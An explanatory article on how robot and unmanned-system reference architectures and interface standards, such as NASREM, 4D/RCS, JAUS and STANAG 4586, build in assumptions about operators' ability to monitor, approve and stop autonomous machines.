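# How reference architectures and standards build assumptions about human oversight into autonomous systems

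## What is a reference architecture, and how can it carry an assumption about people?

A reference architecture is a template that names the components of a class of systems and the relations between them, to guide or constrain many separate designs. Engineers have written such templates for insurance software, military networks and robots. Technical standards similarly fix the messages that components exchange, or the tests that a product has to pass. When a system acts partly on its own, these documents also affect the people who run it. If the template leaves out an operator's screen, or the standard has no "stop" message, the operator of the finished product may have no way to see or halt what it does.

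Human oversight means a person's ability to observe and understand a system, and to approve, change or stop what it does. Committees sometimes decide about oversight openly and sometimes never discuss it. Either way, the result can last a long time because changing a design that many products share may cost more than keeping it. This effect is known as lock-in.

### Templates, frameworks, interfaces and grades

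The Department of Defense's *Reference Architecture Description* (2010) tried to settle what the term meant inside the US military. It says usage varied widely, and defines a reference architecture as an authoritative source on one subject area that "guides and constrains the instantiations of multiple architectures and solutions". An instantiation is a particular design made using the reference architecture as a template. Designers replace each abstract element in the template with a real one, following the rules and standards it specifies. For example, an abstract "operator station" might become a certain tablet running a certain program. If the template contains no operator station, designers can still add one, but nothing in the procedure prompts them to.

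The Department of Defense asked for five elements in any template meant for the whole department:

- a strategic purpose, which covers the goals and the problem to solve
- principles, the high-level rules that reflect an organisation's values
- technical positions, meaning the standards and technical guidance that designs must follow
- patterns, which are reusable models of how the parts relate
- a vocabulary

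None of these parts is specifically about the operator, so an assumption about people can enter through any of them. A principle might hold that a person authorises every departure, and a pattern might show an arrow running straight from planner to motors, with no person in between. An assumption in a principle is likely to last longer than one in a technical position, because the department expected principles to endure and technical positions to change often as industry moved on. Titles are also an unreliable way to identify reference architectures, since the department counted one of its own earlier documents as a reference architecture even though that document never used the term.

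An architecture framework, which is easily confused with a reference architecture, sets rules for describing a system in standard views but doesn't prescribe the system itself. *Framework (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, defines it as the conventions, principles and practices for describing architectures within a field or community. The current international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), places requirements on the description but not on the system described. The US Department of Defense has its own framework, *The DoDAF Architecture Framework Version 2.02* (2010), and expects its branches to conform to it as far as possible. An engineer could follow such a framework fully and still describe a machine that gives people no way to stop it.

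An interface standard specifies the messages and data that two components must exchange, but not how each component works internally. An assurance level sets how rigorously engineers must develop and test a component, based on the harm its failure could cause. On a delivery robot, the brake controller would need a strict level and the lamp that lights the parcel hatch a lenient one.

### What "shall" commits a product to

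Standards give the verbs "shall", "should" and "may" technical meanings. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, define them in the drafting rules for their own committees (ISO/IEC, 2021). "Shall" is reserved for requirements, which state objectively verifiable criteria, and a product that deviates from one cannot claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the committee considers particularly suitable without excluding other options. "May" gives permission. Conformance depends only on the requirements, so a manufacturer can ignore every "should" in a standard and still claim to conform.

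*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) sets out a similar scheme for internet standards. MUST and SHALL are synonyms in this scheme, whereas ISO/IEC keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature. SHOULD is a little more demanding than the ISO/IEC version, because an engineer may depart from it only for valid reasons and after weighing the consequences. MAY means that one vendor can include a feature and another can leave it out, but their products still have to work together.

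Two ISO/IEC drafting rules bear directly on oversight. A standard is binding only if a law or contract refers to it, and committees may include only requirements that somebody can verify, which rules out phrases like "sufficiently strong". A committee can easily require a robot to halt within two seconds of a stop command, because a tester can check that with a stopwatch. It is much harder to require that the operator understand the robot's plan. A committee could specify a trial with real operators and a pass mark, but ISO/IEC warn that testing performance can be complicated, costly and long. Standards therefore probably favour requirements for buttons and messages, which are easier to test, over requirements for comprehension.

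### The supervisor and the loop

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for the usual division of work between a person and an automated machine. The person sets goals and watches, while the machine closes the control loop by sensing the results of its actions and correcting them from moment to moment. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, traces the term to an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries.

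In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer acts on new information with only blanket authorisation from the person. In a broader sense, the term also covers a computer that condenses data into displays, or expands a command into detailed actions, without immediate feedback. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that a supervisor may be unable to tell these situations apart, because he or she sees and acts only through the computer.

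They described the supervisor's work as a cycle: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience. Their simplest example is a lift operator who notices a passenger approaching and presses "door open", overriding the automatic closing. Most systems are harder to supervise, and no one can follow everything that happens in a complex one. Ideally, the system would supply only the information a decision needs, in the most understandable form, draw attention to failures, and suggest actions or at least lay out their likely results. An "approve" or "stop" message does none of this, because it only carries the person's instruction to the machine, and monitoring requires information sent back from the machine.

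Writers on weapons and AI policy have shorter phrases for the same relations. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) defined them for robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared these phrases with the different vocabulary of a 2012 US directive, in which "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons both with and without a supervising operator.

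A human on the loop can have very little control. Human Rights Watch treated some supervised weapons as effectively out of the loop because the supervision was so limited. It also quoted the robotics writer P. W. Singer on the C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its operator has half a second to override the system, and Singer reported that few operators are willing to challenge its decisions.

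In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replaced the spatial picture of a person in or on the loop with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process produces no output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can redirect it. Baum and Laux observed that numbered autonomy scales treat the change from asking for approval to allowing time for a veto as just another step, although the two differ in kind. The test applies to individual decisions, not to whole machines. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A person can still influence the braking by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control.

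Some authors add a position over the loop, where people set objectives and review overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the three positions. Approving each decision is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it degrades into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. Monitoring becomes less reliable as people's attention fades. Reviewing overall performance can handle a high volume of decisions but detects harm to individuals late.

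Researchers disagree about how much credit the approver deserves. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which builds on Baum and Laux, argues that routine approval at a gate provides no oversight, and that true oversight is a form of being on the loop. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to indiscriminate use of the loop metaphor because it makes systems look safe while hiding what the person does. The causal test answers part of their objection by requiring a designer to state which decisions wait for a person. As Baum and Laux acknowledge, it does not establish whether that person has the information, skill and authority to decide well.

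### Four ways to carry an assumption

The most visible way a reference architecture can carry an assumption about people is by requiring a component for the operator. If the architecture includes an operator interface, through which a person monitors or commands the system, every design that follows it will have one, though this requirement alone doesn't determine what the interface displays.

A document can also define a message, such as "approve" or "stop". This guarantees that components from different makers interpret the command the same way, but not that anyone is able to send it.

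Assumptions about people can also enter, less obviously, through risk ratings. Suppose a safety analyst assumes that a remote operator will stop a robot within three seconds whenever its obstacle sensor fails. A sensor failure then looks less harmful, so the sensor's software may qualify for a lower assurance level and lighter testing. The safety case now depends on the operator, and if they are watching another robot when the sensor fails, the lighter testing is not justified. This assumption need not appear in the architecture's list of components or messages.

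Finally, a committee can declare human oversight out of scope. This is often reasonable. ISO/IEC accept that a standard need not cover every characteristic of a product, and that which ones it covers depends on its aims. A committee that wants two companies' components to communicate may have no expertise in control rooms. The decision about oversight then passes to the manufacturer, the buyer or a regulator. Unlike silence, an explicit exclusion alerts them that they have this decision to make.

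### A delivery robot and its "approve route" message

A company that runs delivery robots on city pavements might buy the robots from one manufacturer and the control-room consoles from another. An interface standard lists the messages that the robots and consoles exchange. Before each trip the robot proposes a route, and the committee writing the standard has to decide the status of one reply, "approve route".

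The text can make the approval message mandatory in two ways. If it says "the robot shall accept the message", a conforming robot has to receive and process the approval, but it may depart before the approval arrives. Only a requirement such as "the robot shall not depart until it has received the message" creates an approval gate, a point where the system must wait for a person's consent. Both requirements look the same in a list of supported features.

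Under Bradner's rule, a product with an optional feature must be prepared to work with a product that lacks it, apart from the feature itself. If approval is optional, a robot that can wait for approval will sometimes be connected to a console that cannot send it. If the robot then does not move, the two products hardly work together. The natural solution is to let the robot depart without approval whenever the console lacks the message, so control rooms with those consoles have no approval step.

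If the standard doesn't include the message, the manufacturer may still add its own version. Consoles from other companies will not support it, so the buyer can no longer choose suppliers freely, as the standard was meant to allow.

| Status of "approve route" | What a conforming robot may do | What the operator can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory, and the robot must wait for it | Depart only after an approval arrives | A gate before each trip |
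| Mandatory, but the robot need only accept it | Depart before the approval arrives | A command that the robot recognises |
| Optional | Omit the message, or drop the wait when the console cannot send it | Nothing, until he or she knows both products |
| Absent | Depart on its own, or use a private message | Nothing from the standard |

Even the strictest version can leave the operator without usable control. The standard governs the approval message but not how the console produces it, so a console could send approvals automatically and a tester at the robot's end would see no difference. The console might also show the operator a route number but no map. If the list of messages has no "reject", an operator who dislikes a route can only withhold approval and leave the robot waiting on the pavement. Approving a route also doesn't protect a child who later runs in front of the robot, because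 stopping it requires a separate command.

Too much work can also make oversight fail, even with a well-designed console. If one operator serves 60 robots and each proposes a new route every five minutes, the operator receives 720 requests an hour. That allows five seconds for each request and leaves no time to watch the robots already moving. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe the same problem among users of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a person's behalf. The users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening in the loop.

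A committee could close some of these gaps with requirements that a tester can check, such as a map on the console, a "reject" message and a stop that works within two seconds. An interface standard can less easily control the ratio of robots to operators, because in this example the company that runs the fleet decides how many robots each person watches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interfaces second.

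## Where did the first robot control architectures put the human operator?

In the 1980s NASA planned to equip its Freedom space station with the Flight Telerobotic Servicer, a robot with arms and cameras. A person can steer a telerobot from a distance, and it can also do some tasks by itself. NASA wanted one control system for both, and it sponsored the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, to write a reference architecture for that system.

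Albus, McCain and Lumia (1989) revised the 1987 first edition of *NASA/NBS Standard Reference Model for Telerobot Control System Architecture (NASREM)* and offered it as a reference document and guideline. They took its structure from the Real-time Control System (RCS), a family of designs that NIST had developed for laboratory robots and then for an experimental machine shop. They also credited Sheridan's work on supervisory control.

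### Six levels with three parts each

NASREM divides control among six levels. Each level takes a command from the level above and breaks it into smaller commands for the level below, until level 1 drives the motors. Each level works roughly ten times more slowly than the one below it and looks roughly ten times further ahead. A person could enter commands at any level.

| Level | What it does | How far it plans ahead | What an operator could enter |
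|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Operations control | Assigns satellites, robots and supplies to service bays | Over 1 hour | New priorities, added or deleted jobs, a changed schedule |
| 5. Service bay | Schedules the work on a whole satellite | Over 10 minutes | Changes to the servicing plan, or to which robot works in which bay |
| 4. Object/task | Turns a job on one object into movements of arms and cameras | 30 seconds | A job on an object picked out on a television image |
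| 3. Elemental move | Turns a named movement into a path clear of obstacles | 2 seconds | A named movement or a key pose |
| 2. Primitive | Computes a smooth, efficient trajectory | 0.3 seconds | A safe pathway |
| 1. Servo | Turns the trajectory into joint movements and motor currents | 0.015 seconds | Joystick movements, or control of each joint |

Every level has the same three parts. World modelling keeps the system's best estimate of its surroundings and its own state. Sensory processing compares the model's predictions with what the sensors detect, and the system uses the differences to correct the model. Task decomposition turns the incoming command into a plan and carries it out.

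Task decomposition takes three steps. A job assignment manager divides the task among subsystems, such as the left arm and the right camera. A planner for each subsystem then tries possible sequences of actions. The world model predicts and scores the result of each sequence, and the planner keeps the best sequence. Finally, an executor sends the actions one at a time to the level below and checks progress.

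Commands travel down a strict tree, in which each module has only one supervisor at a time. The tree can change, for example when a robot moves to another service bay. Data moves much more freely, because all the modules share a global memory. This is a database of every input and output, and any module can in principle read any part of it.

People also appear inside the tree. In one example from Albus and colleagues, a service bay contains two robots, an astronaut, a berthing fixture and a store of tool kits, and level 5 has a task scheduler for each. The astronaut therefore receives jobs from the same software that commands the robots.

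### What the operator could see and do

The operator interface ran alongside the whole hierarchy. A person on the station or on the ground could use it to watch the robot, stop it, slow it down, back it up or replace its next action.

The skill and effort required of the operator depended on the level. At level 1 the operator moved the robot directly, either with a joystick or, one step closer to the motors, with a replica of the robot's arm or a separate control for each joint. At level 3 the operator could choose a movement from a menu, such as "move gripper to pose Y", and let the software work out the path. At level 6 the operator managed a workload and moved nothing directly. A human planner could also take over assigning satellites and robots to bays, after using the world model to compare the likely results.

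The operator could also have partial control. An operator might turn a camera while the robot carried it along, or the system might blend the operator's command with the automatic controller's by giving each a percentage weight. If the joystick commands 10 centimetres a second with a weight of 70 per cent, and the automatic controller commands 2 with a weight of 30 per cent, the arm moves at 7.6 centimetres a second.

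Operators also need information from the machine to supervise it, as Sheridan and Hennessy had stressed, and NASREM made a lot of it available. Because everything was in global memory, a display could show the robot's maps, its confidence in what it had recognised, its current priorities and its planned actions. Graphics drawn over a television picture could show where the robot's world model differed from what the operator saw. The interface could also simulate a planned move before the robot made it. Albus and colleagues presented most of these as things the interface could do, without specifying which ones a given operator must have.

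NASREM allowed a person to enter the hierarchy "at any time of his choosing", but interruptions would take effect only at frequent fixed points, either at a tick of the system's clock or when a subtask ended. In the example given, the clock ticks every millisecond, a delay no operator would notice. Waiting for a subtask to end could take much longer. In the model's illustrative timings, a new command leaves level 3 about every tenth of a second, level 4 every second, level 5 every ten seconds and level 6 every 1.7 minutes. An operator who wanted to halt an arm before a collision could not wait for a level 5 subtask to end. NASREM left the choice of interruption points to the designer, so two systems could both follow the model and differ greatly in how fast they stopped.

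### Interrupting a satellite repair

Suppose satellite A needs repair. Level 6 allocates it to bay 1, along with two robots and the necessary parts, and issues the command "repair satellite A". Level 5 breaks the repair into jobs on single objects and assigns one robot to replace a faulty module. Level 4 divides that job among the robot's arms, cameras and stabiliser, and produces movements such as "approach grasp point", "grasp" and "depart". Level 3 turns the approach into a series of poses that avoid the satellite's antenna. Level 2 smooths these into a trajectory with a new point every 16 milliseconds, and level 1 updates the motors every millisecond.

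As the right arm approaches the module, an operator sees on the television picture that the software has drawn the module's outline to one side of its real position. The arm is about to grasp in the wrong place, so the operator takes over at level 1 with a joystick. The interface checks the input, converts it to the proper format and passes it on at the next permitted moment. Level 1 still turns commands into joint movements, but the levels above no longer direct the arm.

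After backing the arm away, the operator drags the outline across the image until it nearly fits, and the software completes the match. Automatic work can then resume from the arm's new position or from the point where it was interrupted. The old plan may no longer be valid, and Albus and colleagues used the term "confusion" for the state of a level without a usable plan. They considered what the robot does while it computes a new plan to be an important issue, but did not settle it.

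The operator could have entered at level 3 instead and ordered the arm to back away ten inches. That would have been easier, but level 3 would have planned the retreat with the same faulty model. Entering at a higher level saves work only if the software below uses an accurate model of the world.

### Commands without a sender

The takeover is technically simple. Each module reads its commands from a fixed place in global memory. The operator takes control through a terminal that writes a command to that place, and the module carries it out as it would a command from the level above. Albus and colleagues noted that modules "need not know" which of the two sent it.

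This design let engineers build one set of modules for both manual and automatic work, and add an operator at a new level without redesigning anything below. They could also later replace the operator with software that issued the same commands, and the modules below would work as before. This suited NASA, which wanted a system that could become more autonomous over time.

The disadvantage is that a command does not show whether a person or a planner gave it, so if an arm damages a satellite, investigators need some other record to find out. Each command had a unique identification number, which the receiving module repeated back. A log at the operator's terminal could therefore have shown who gave the command, but NASREM did not require one. When the system blended human and automatic inputs, the resulting command had no single author.

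A module that cannot identify the sender cannot apply a rule such as "cut this cable only if a person orders it". Requiring human approval would need an extra signal or a separate check. The model defined levels of authority for programmers, from those who could only view variables to those who could edit the operating system, but not for operators.

### A safety system that stays on

NASREM also called for a safety system, separate from the control system, to keep the robot out of forbidden regions of physical space and of "state space", which covers conditions such as speed and force. The safety system was to run in every mode, including when a person had full control, because Albus and colleagues wanted protection from operator error as well as from failed sensors and controls.

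The safety system was to have its own world model and update it from redundant sensors. In the repair example, the main model has the module in the wrong place. A safety check based on that model would repeat the mistake, but a second model with its own sensors might catch it. The two systems would also test each other periodically and send error messages if they found a fault.

Albus and colleagues expected that an independent safety system might have to be as sophisticated as the control system, or more so. Independence also limited the operator's authority. If a faulty safety sensor blocked a movement that the operator knew to be harmless, somebody would have to decide whether the operator could override the safety system. NASREM said only that the system should take "appropriate action" when it detected an anomaly.

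### What engineers built from NASREM

NASA cancelled the Flight Telerobotic Servicer in 1991, before it had flown, so nobody tested NASREM's operator interface in orbit on the robot NIST had designed it for. The remaining evidence comes from designs and laboratories, and most of it concerns the architecture's lowest levels.

*An Approach to Telerobot Computing Architecture* (Fiala and Lumia, 1990) presents a computing design for one arm and the hand controller that steers it. Fiala and Lumia treated the hand controller as part of the operator interface, with its own servo and primitive levels. The arm follows the operator's hand, and the hand controller pushes back with a force based on what the arm's sensor measures. They calculated that seven processors could complete this loop in 10 milliseconds. They based this figure on timings that Martin Marietta, the servicer's contractor, had published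 for its own software, plus 20 per cent for communication, and not on a test of the finished system. The design left the upper levels and the safety system to be added later, using spare slots in the hardware.

Fiala and Lumia also listed HARPS, a NASREM-based telerobot control system that its developers described in 1989 as complete and working. Another laboratory system with a similar design was under development at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

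Four years later, Albus, Quintero and Lumia (1994), in *An Overview of NASREM*, described NIST's own testbed, which combined a commercial robot arm, a vision system and six processors. They reported detailed interfaces between modules for the servo and primitive levels only. NIST had derived these by collecting the published control algorithms and working out what data each one needed. It planned to do the same for the other levels, but less had been published on the higher ones.

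The operator functions engineered in detail were thus mainly those for someone using a hand controller. Functions such as inspecting a plan at level 4 or changing priorities at level 6 existed only in outline. The wording also weakened between the 1989 edition, in which each level of task decomposition "provides" an interface for taking control, and the 1994 overview, in which each level "may provide" one and the operator can enter at any time "if so designed". However, the overview still included "allow human interface at any node" among its rules of thumb for designers.

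### From the space station to the battlefield

NIST also used RCS for undersea vehicles, a heavy-lifting field robot and a semi-autonomous land vehicle. In 1997 it adapted the design for Demo III, a US Army programme to develop experimental unmanned ground vehicles. *4-D/RCS* (Albus, 1997) combined RCS with a German machine-vision method for driving.

The stated aim was "supervised autonomy", in which a vehicle would accept a mission from a human supervisor and carry it out "with, or without, direct communication" from that person. The vehicle could also be driven directly or by remote control, and one supervisor might oversee up to six vehicles. The operator would have a digital map, set waypoints and formations, and see possible targets in separate windows.

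Poor radio links were a major reason for this aim. Albus expected the vehicles to spend most of their time out of line of sight, with links that often failed and carried at most 20 kilobytes a second. An Army operator would see only what the link could carry, whereas a space station operator might look into any part of the robot's memory. The Army vehicles therefore had to work for long periods without human intervention.

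By version 2.0, *4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) had extended the hierarchy to eight levels, from single actuators up to a battalion. It had also added a fourth main function, value judgment, which scores plans by cost, risk and benefit. Every node, the unit that combines these functions at one level, could connect to the operator interface. A person could also take the place of a node, because the hierarchy copied the Army's chain of command. A platoon node, for example, might be software or a platoon commander with staff.

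The interventions again differed by level. A battalion commander could change priorities, alter tactics or reallocate resources. An operator could steer through a difficult spot at the vehicle level, interrupt a sequence of operations one level lower, and switch or move a single actuator at the bottom level. The interface also let an operator verify targets and authorise the use of weapons. Albus and colleagues described this authorisation as something the operator could do, but their description does not require a weapon to wait for it.

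Each vehicle carried a "surrogate chain of command" for times when the link failed. This set of software nodes stood in for the section, platoon and company above the vehicle and estimated what those superiors would order. The vehicle would keep following the goals, priorities and rules of engagement that human commanders had set earlier. In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor was on the loop only while the radio worked, and after that had only the anticipatory control exercised beforehand.

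The most consistent provision for operator control was the ability to stop the vehicle. Albus and colleagues listed the commands that Demo III vehicles would accept at each level, and "E-stop" and "Abort" appear in every list, from the section of several vehicles down to the individual actuator. "Pause/Resume" appears in every list except the actuator's. NASREM had described stopping as one of the operator's powers, and Demo III made it a named command that each level had to accept. A distant operator still needed a working link to send the command, and a vehicle that lost contact would continue its mission by default.

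Commands still did not identify their sender. Each had at least six elements: an action, a goal and a time for reaching it, and the same three for the next step. One example, in program code, sends a vehicle to the crest of a hill. It also includes a speed limit and a stealthiness setting from 1 to 100 per cent, but nothing to show whether the order came from a soldier or a planner.

Demo III produced experimental vehicles designed to carry laser range-finders, stereo and infrared cameras, satellite navigation and optional surveillance equipment. Albus and colleagues specified planning times, map sizes and plan formats for the five levels of their control system. They were also connecting an implementation of 4D/RCS to an Army combat simulation so that real and virtual vehicles could exercise together. NIST later built a separate framework, ALFUS, for grading autonomy, and JAUS, a military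 message standard, was meant to let robots and control stations from different suppliers work together.

The operator interface received much less engineering detail. The guidelines in the 2002 document have separate chapters on behaviour generation, world modelling, value judgment, the knowledge database and sensory processing, but none on the operator interface. A contractor following them would have had detailed advice on how the vehicle should plan and perceive, but would have had to design the soldier's screen largely without guidance.

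## What did military interface standards and architecture frameworks require of the operator?

In the 1990s the US military often bought a robot with its own controller, and neither worked with anything else. The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS) was meant to end this by giving all unmanned vehicles and control stations one set of messages. *The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, A Set of SAE Interoperability Standards*, a paper from the engineering society SAE International, dates the project to 1998, under the Defense Department's Joint Robotics Program. Wade, an Army engineer who led part of the work, traces it back to 1995 in his presentation *Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems*. According to his timeline, the programme made JAUS mandatory for all its ground-vehicle projects in February 1998.

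The Defense Department extended JAUS to every class of unmanned system in 2002, and SAE adopted it as an industry standard in 2004. The Navy later required it for unmanned boats and submarines, and an advisory board of bomb squad commanders required it for federally funded robots from fiscal year 2008. An assumption in JAUS about operators could therefore affect many machines.

### How JAUS divides a system

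*The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems Reference Architecture Specification* (2007) describes a system as a group of separate units called subsystems, such as a vehicle or an operator control unit, the console a person uses to command the vehicle. Each subsystem contains one or more nodes, or computing units, such as a vision processor. Nodes run components, which are pieces of software that each perform one function. For example, the Global Pose Sensor component reports a vehicle's position and orientation.

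The specification's only absolute requirement is that every message between two JAUS components be in JAUS format. The engineer decides almost everything else, including which components to install and on how many nodes. A system can therefore conform without an operator control unit, though real designs often have one. The US Navy's AEODRS bomb-disposal robots, for instance, pair a control unit with a vehicle.

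JAUS has so few requirements because its designers wanted it to suit any unmanned system. Descriptions of the architecture commonly list five principles of independence:

- vehicle platform: the standard assumes nothing about the type of vehicle
- mission: developers can build one vehicle for several missions, possibly with removable equipment
- computer hardware: a vehicle can use new computers as they appear
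- technology: a designer can detect obstacles with a camera, a laser or something else
- operator use: the user decides how to operate the system

The 2007 specification lists only the first four. Wade included the fifth as "Operation Independence" and added a sixth for communications links. Under the operator-use principle, a buyer can have a person steer with a joystick, approve plans or just watch. Wade also wanted JAUS to support a system as it evolved from remote control towards autonomy. A rule that a person must approve every movement would have worked against that aim.

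Two components have overall command. The System Commander coordinates several subsystems, and the Subsystem Commander plans missions and issues commands within a single subsystem. The specification allows "humans or … computer resources, or both" to do either job. If a person does the job, the screen and controls count as part of the component, so the rest of the system interacts with a soldier at a console in the same way as with a planning program.

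NASREM had also made human and automatic commands interchangeable, but its modules had no way to identify a command's source. The header of a JAUS message includes its source's address, so a log of messages could show which console or computer sent an order, but not who was at the console or whether anyone was there.

### How a controller gains and loses control

SAE International later reorganised JAUS into sets of services, each with its own messages and rules. Its *AS5710A JAUS Core Service Set* includes Access Control, a service that manages exclusive control for safety-critical operations. The *HTML JAUS Reference* from OpenJAUS, a company that makes JAUS software, reproduces the definitions. A would-be controller sends a request with an authority code from 0 to 255, and higher codes take precedence.

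Suppose that a robot arm has a default authority of 50. Control might then change hands as follows:

1. The operator's console, with authority 100, requests control. The arm accepts, and from then on obeys only that console.
2. A planning program with authority 80 requests control. The arm replies "insufficient authority".
3. A supervisor's console with authority 200 requests control. The arm accepts, and notifies the first console that it has lost control.
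4. The supervisor's console releases the arm, or sends nothing until a timer runs out. The arm now has no controller, and its authority value returns to 50.

Under the table of rules in OpenJAUS's *AccessControl*, a controller needs higher authority than the current one to take over, and the current controller can restart the timer by repeating its request. The timer prevents a broken console from holding the arm indefinitely. But a program can repeat the request automatically, so a running timer shows that the console's software is working, not that its operator is paying attention.

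According to OpenJAUS's *Message ConfirmControl* (2019), a component may refuse control even to the highest authority, replying "not available" if it does not support interruption or is busy with an operation that prevents a transfer.

The controller can be a program rather than a person. The status report defined in OpenJAUS's *Message ReportControl* gives the controller's subsystem, node and component numbers and its authority code, but has no field for a person. If an engineer gives the planning program authority 200 and the operator's console 100, the program can take control of the arm from the operator, who can't regain it until the program releases it or the timer runs out. A buyer could prevent this by reserving the highest values for consoles, but these rules don't require it.

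### Emergencies and lost contact

The emergency rules give an operator more protection. According to *JAUS::SetEmergency Class Reference*, the documentation of a JAUS software library, a component that receives an emergency command must enter an emergency state, and the sender must mark the message as safety-critical. OpenJAUS's *Management* allows only the controller to shut a component down, put it on standby or resume its work, but does not limit the emergency command to the controller. An operator with low authority can therefore stop a component that a planning program controls, but a faulty component could also stop it.

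When the component receives an emergency command, it stores an identifier, and a message can clear the emergency only if its identifier matches a stored one. This apparently keeps one sender from cancelling another's stop.

The US Army's UGV Interoperability Profile, which specifies how unmanned ground vehicles should use JAUS and adds further messages, includes a service for commanding the whole vehicle. OpenJAUS's *PlatformState* lists the service's commands, which include emergency, shutdown and "render useless". Only the vehicle's controller can use these commands, so if software controls the vehicle, an operator at another console would have to send the ordinary emergency message to the components instead.

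If contact fails, the timer releases the component from its controller, but the Access Control rules don't specify what the vehicle does next. The Army profile offers four behaviours, which OpenJAUS's *Message ReportCommsLostCapabilities* lists: stop, continue the mission, move to a position, or retrace its path. A vehicle reports which of these it supports. It can also report its policy as "disabled", which OpenJAUS's *Message ReportCommsLostStatus* defines as having no policy set. SAE International's *AS8024 JAUS Autonomous Capabilities Service Set* (2025) also includes a manager for such policies.

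As with the 4D/RCS vehicles, the operator's influence after the link fails depends on the policy that somebody chose beforehand.

### What the Army profile added

Mazzara (2016), the Army's lead for robotics interoperability, described how the Army wrote the profile into its contracts. Officials prepare a document stating how the profile applies to a particular programme and include it in the request for proposals as a technical requirement. A government laboratory can test the product for about $20,000, and the first tests take place before the decision to start production. The Army's test software checks whether the product sends the right messages and follows the right sequence of states, so it can detect a missing "release control" message but not whether the operator is confused.

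The profile requires more for the operator than JAUS alone does. It has a separate part on operator control units, with requirements for their user interfaces, and it adds a way to request control. Under the basic JAUS rules, a controller with higher authority takes over. With the profile's handoff service, set out in OpenJAUS's *EnhancedAccessControl*, the vehicle queues requests, and each can be denied, deferred or accepted. OpenJAUS's *RequestHandoff* (2019) shows that a request includes a written explanation as well as an authority code. The operator in control could weigh an explanation such as "I can see the doorway and you can't" before answering, but the message format doesn't ensure that a person reads it.

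### Unmanned aircraft and STANAG 4586

NATO had a similar problem with unmanned aircraft, because its members had bought national systems with incompatible data links and message formats. *STANAG 4586* (2012), the third edition of a standardisation agreement, sets out common interfaces between ground stations, aircraft and military command systems. Members can implement it in whole or in part, depending on how closely they want their systems to work together.

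The core control system is the central component, and it is the part of the ground station that a person uses. It exchanges standard messages with a vehicle-specific module, which translates them into the private format of one type of aircraft. The aircraft's manufacturer would generally supply this module, and parts of it can run on the ground or on board. NATO also assigned the most time-critical control functions to the module so, as in Sheridan and Hennessy's supervisory control, the operator's station doesn't have to handle the fastest control loops.

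Unlike JAUS, the agreement requires an operator interface. The core system "shall" provide one that enables a qualified operator to conduct all phases of a mission. An appendix lists the information the station must display and the inputs it must accept, but does not specify the number of screens or switches, and stations need not look alike. The station must also be able to show information that is specific to one aircraft and has no standard message. The definitions distinguish a warning, which requires immediate action, from a caution, which requires immediate awareness, and an advisory, which is less urgent than either.

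The agreement grades cooperation between systems on five levels of interoperability:

| Level | What a station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive an aircraft's sensor data indirectly |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

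These levels measure what a station can exchange with an aircraft, not how autonomous the aircraft is. They are independent of one another, so a station can control a camera without controlling the aircraft that carries it. A station can also qualify at levels 3 to 5 for control only or monitoring only. At "level 4, control only", an operator could command an aircraft without receiving its status, and would have to rely on somebody at another station to monitor it.

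NATO explicitly excluded from the agreement how skilled operators must be and how forces should organise joint operations, though it said that standards for operator proficiency were also needed. The later version, NATO's *Standard Interfaces of Unmanned Aircraft (UA) Control System (UCS)* (2017), repeats both exclusions. Nations therefore had clear notice that they were responsible for training and procedures.

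### Handing an aircraft from a ship to a shore station

Suppose a frigate launches an unmanned aircraft to help an army unit ashore. Before the flight, the ship's operator plans the route and chooses what the aircraft should do if it loses its data link, such as flying a pre-programmed recovery route. NATO calls these choices "rules of safety". The operator has to decide how much priority to give the emergency action over finishing the mission.

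The shore station needs a radio terminal compatible with the aircraft's. It may also need the right vehicle-specific module, which engineers should have integrated and tested in advance. An aircraft that directly uses the standard messages and data link does not need this module.

The ship launches the aircraft using its level 5 functions. Near the coast, the shore station requests level 4 control of the aircraft and level 3 control of its camera. The request goes to the vehicle-specific module, which replies with the levels it has granted. Once the ship gives up control, the shore operator can change the route and point the camera, while the ship can keep a monitoring role. The shore station cannot land the aircraft without level 5, so it must return control to the ship before recovery.

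The agreement makes the technical transfer possible but leaves the forces involved to decide much of what the operators do and say during it. The nations' own plans for joint operations would cover, for example, whether the two operators confirm the handover by voice and whether the ship's operator mentions that the aircraft is low on fuel. If the link fails during the transfer, the aircraft follows rules that the ship's operator chose before take-off and that the shore operator may never have seen.

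### Where people appear in architecture frameworks

DoD (2004) organised version 1.0 of DoDAF, the US framework, into operational, systems and technical views. People appear mainly in the operational view, where one diagram shows the relationships between organisations or roles, such as which headquarters commands a drone unit. Other diagrams show the activities in a mission and the information that units exchange. These diagrams need not show how many aircraft each operator watches, or what happens when the operator is tired.

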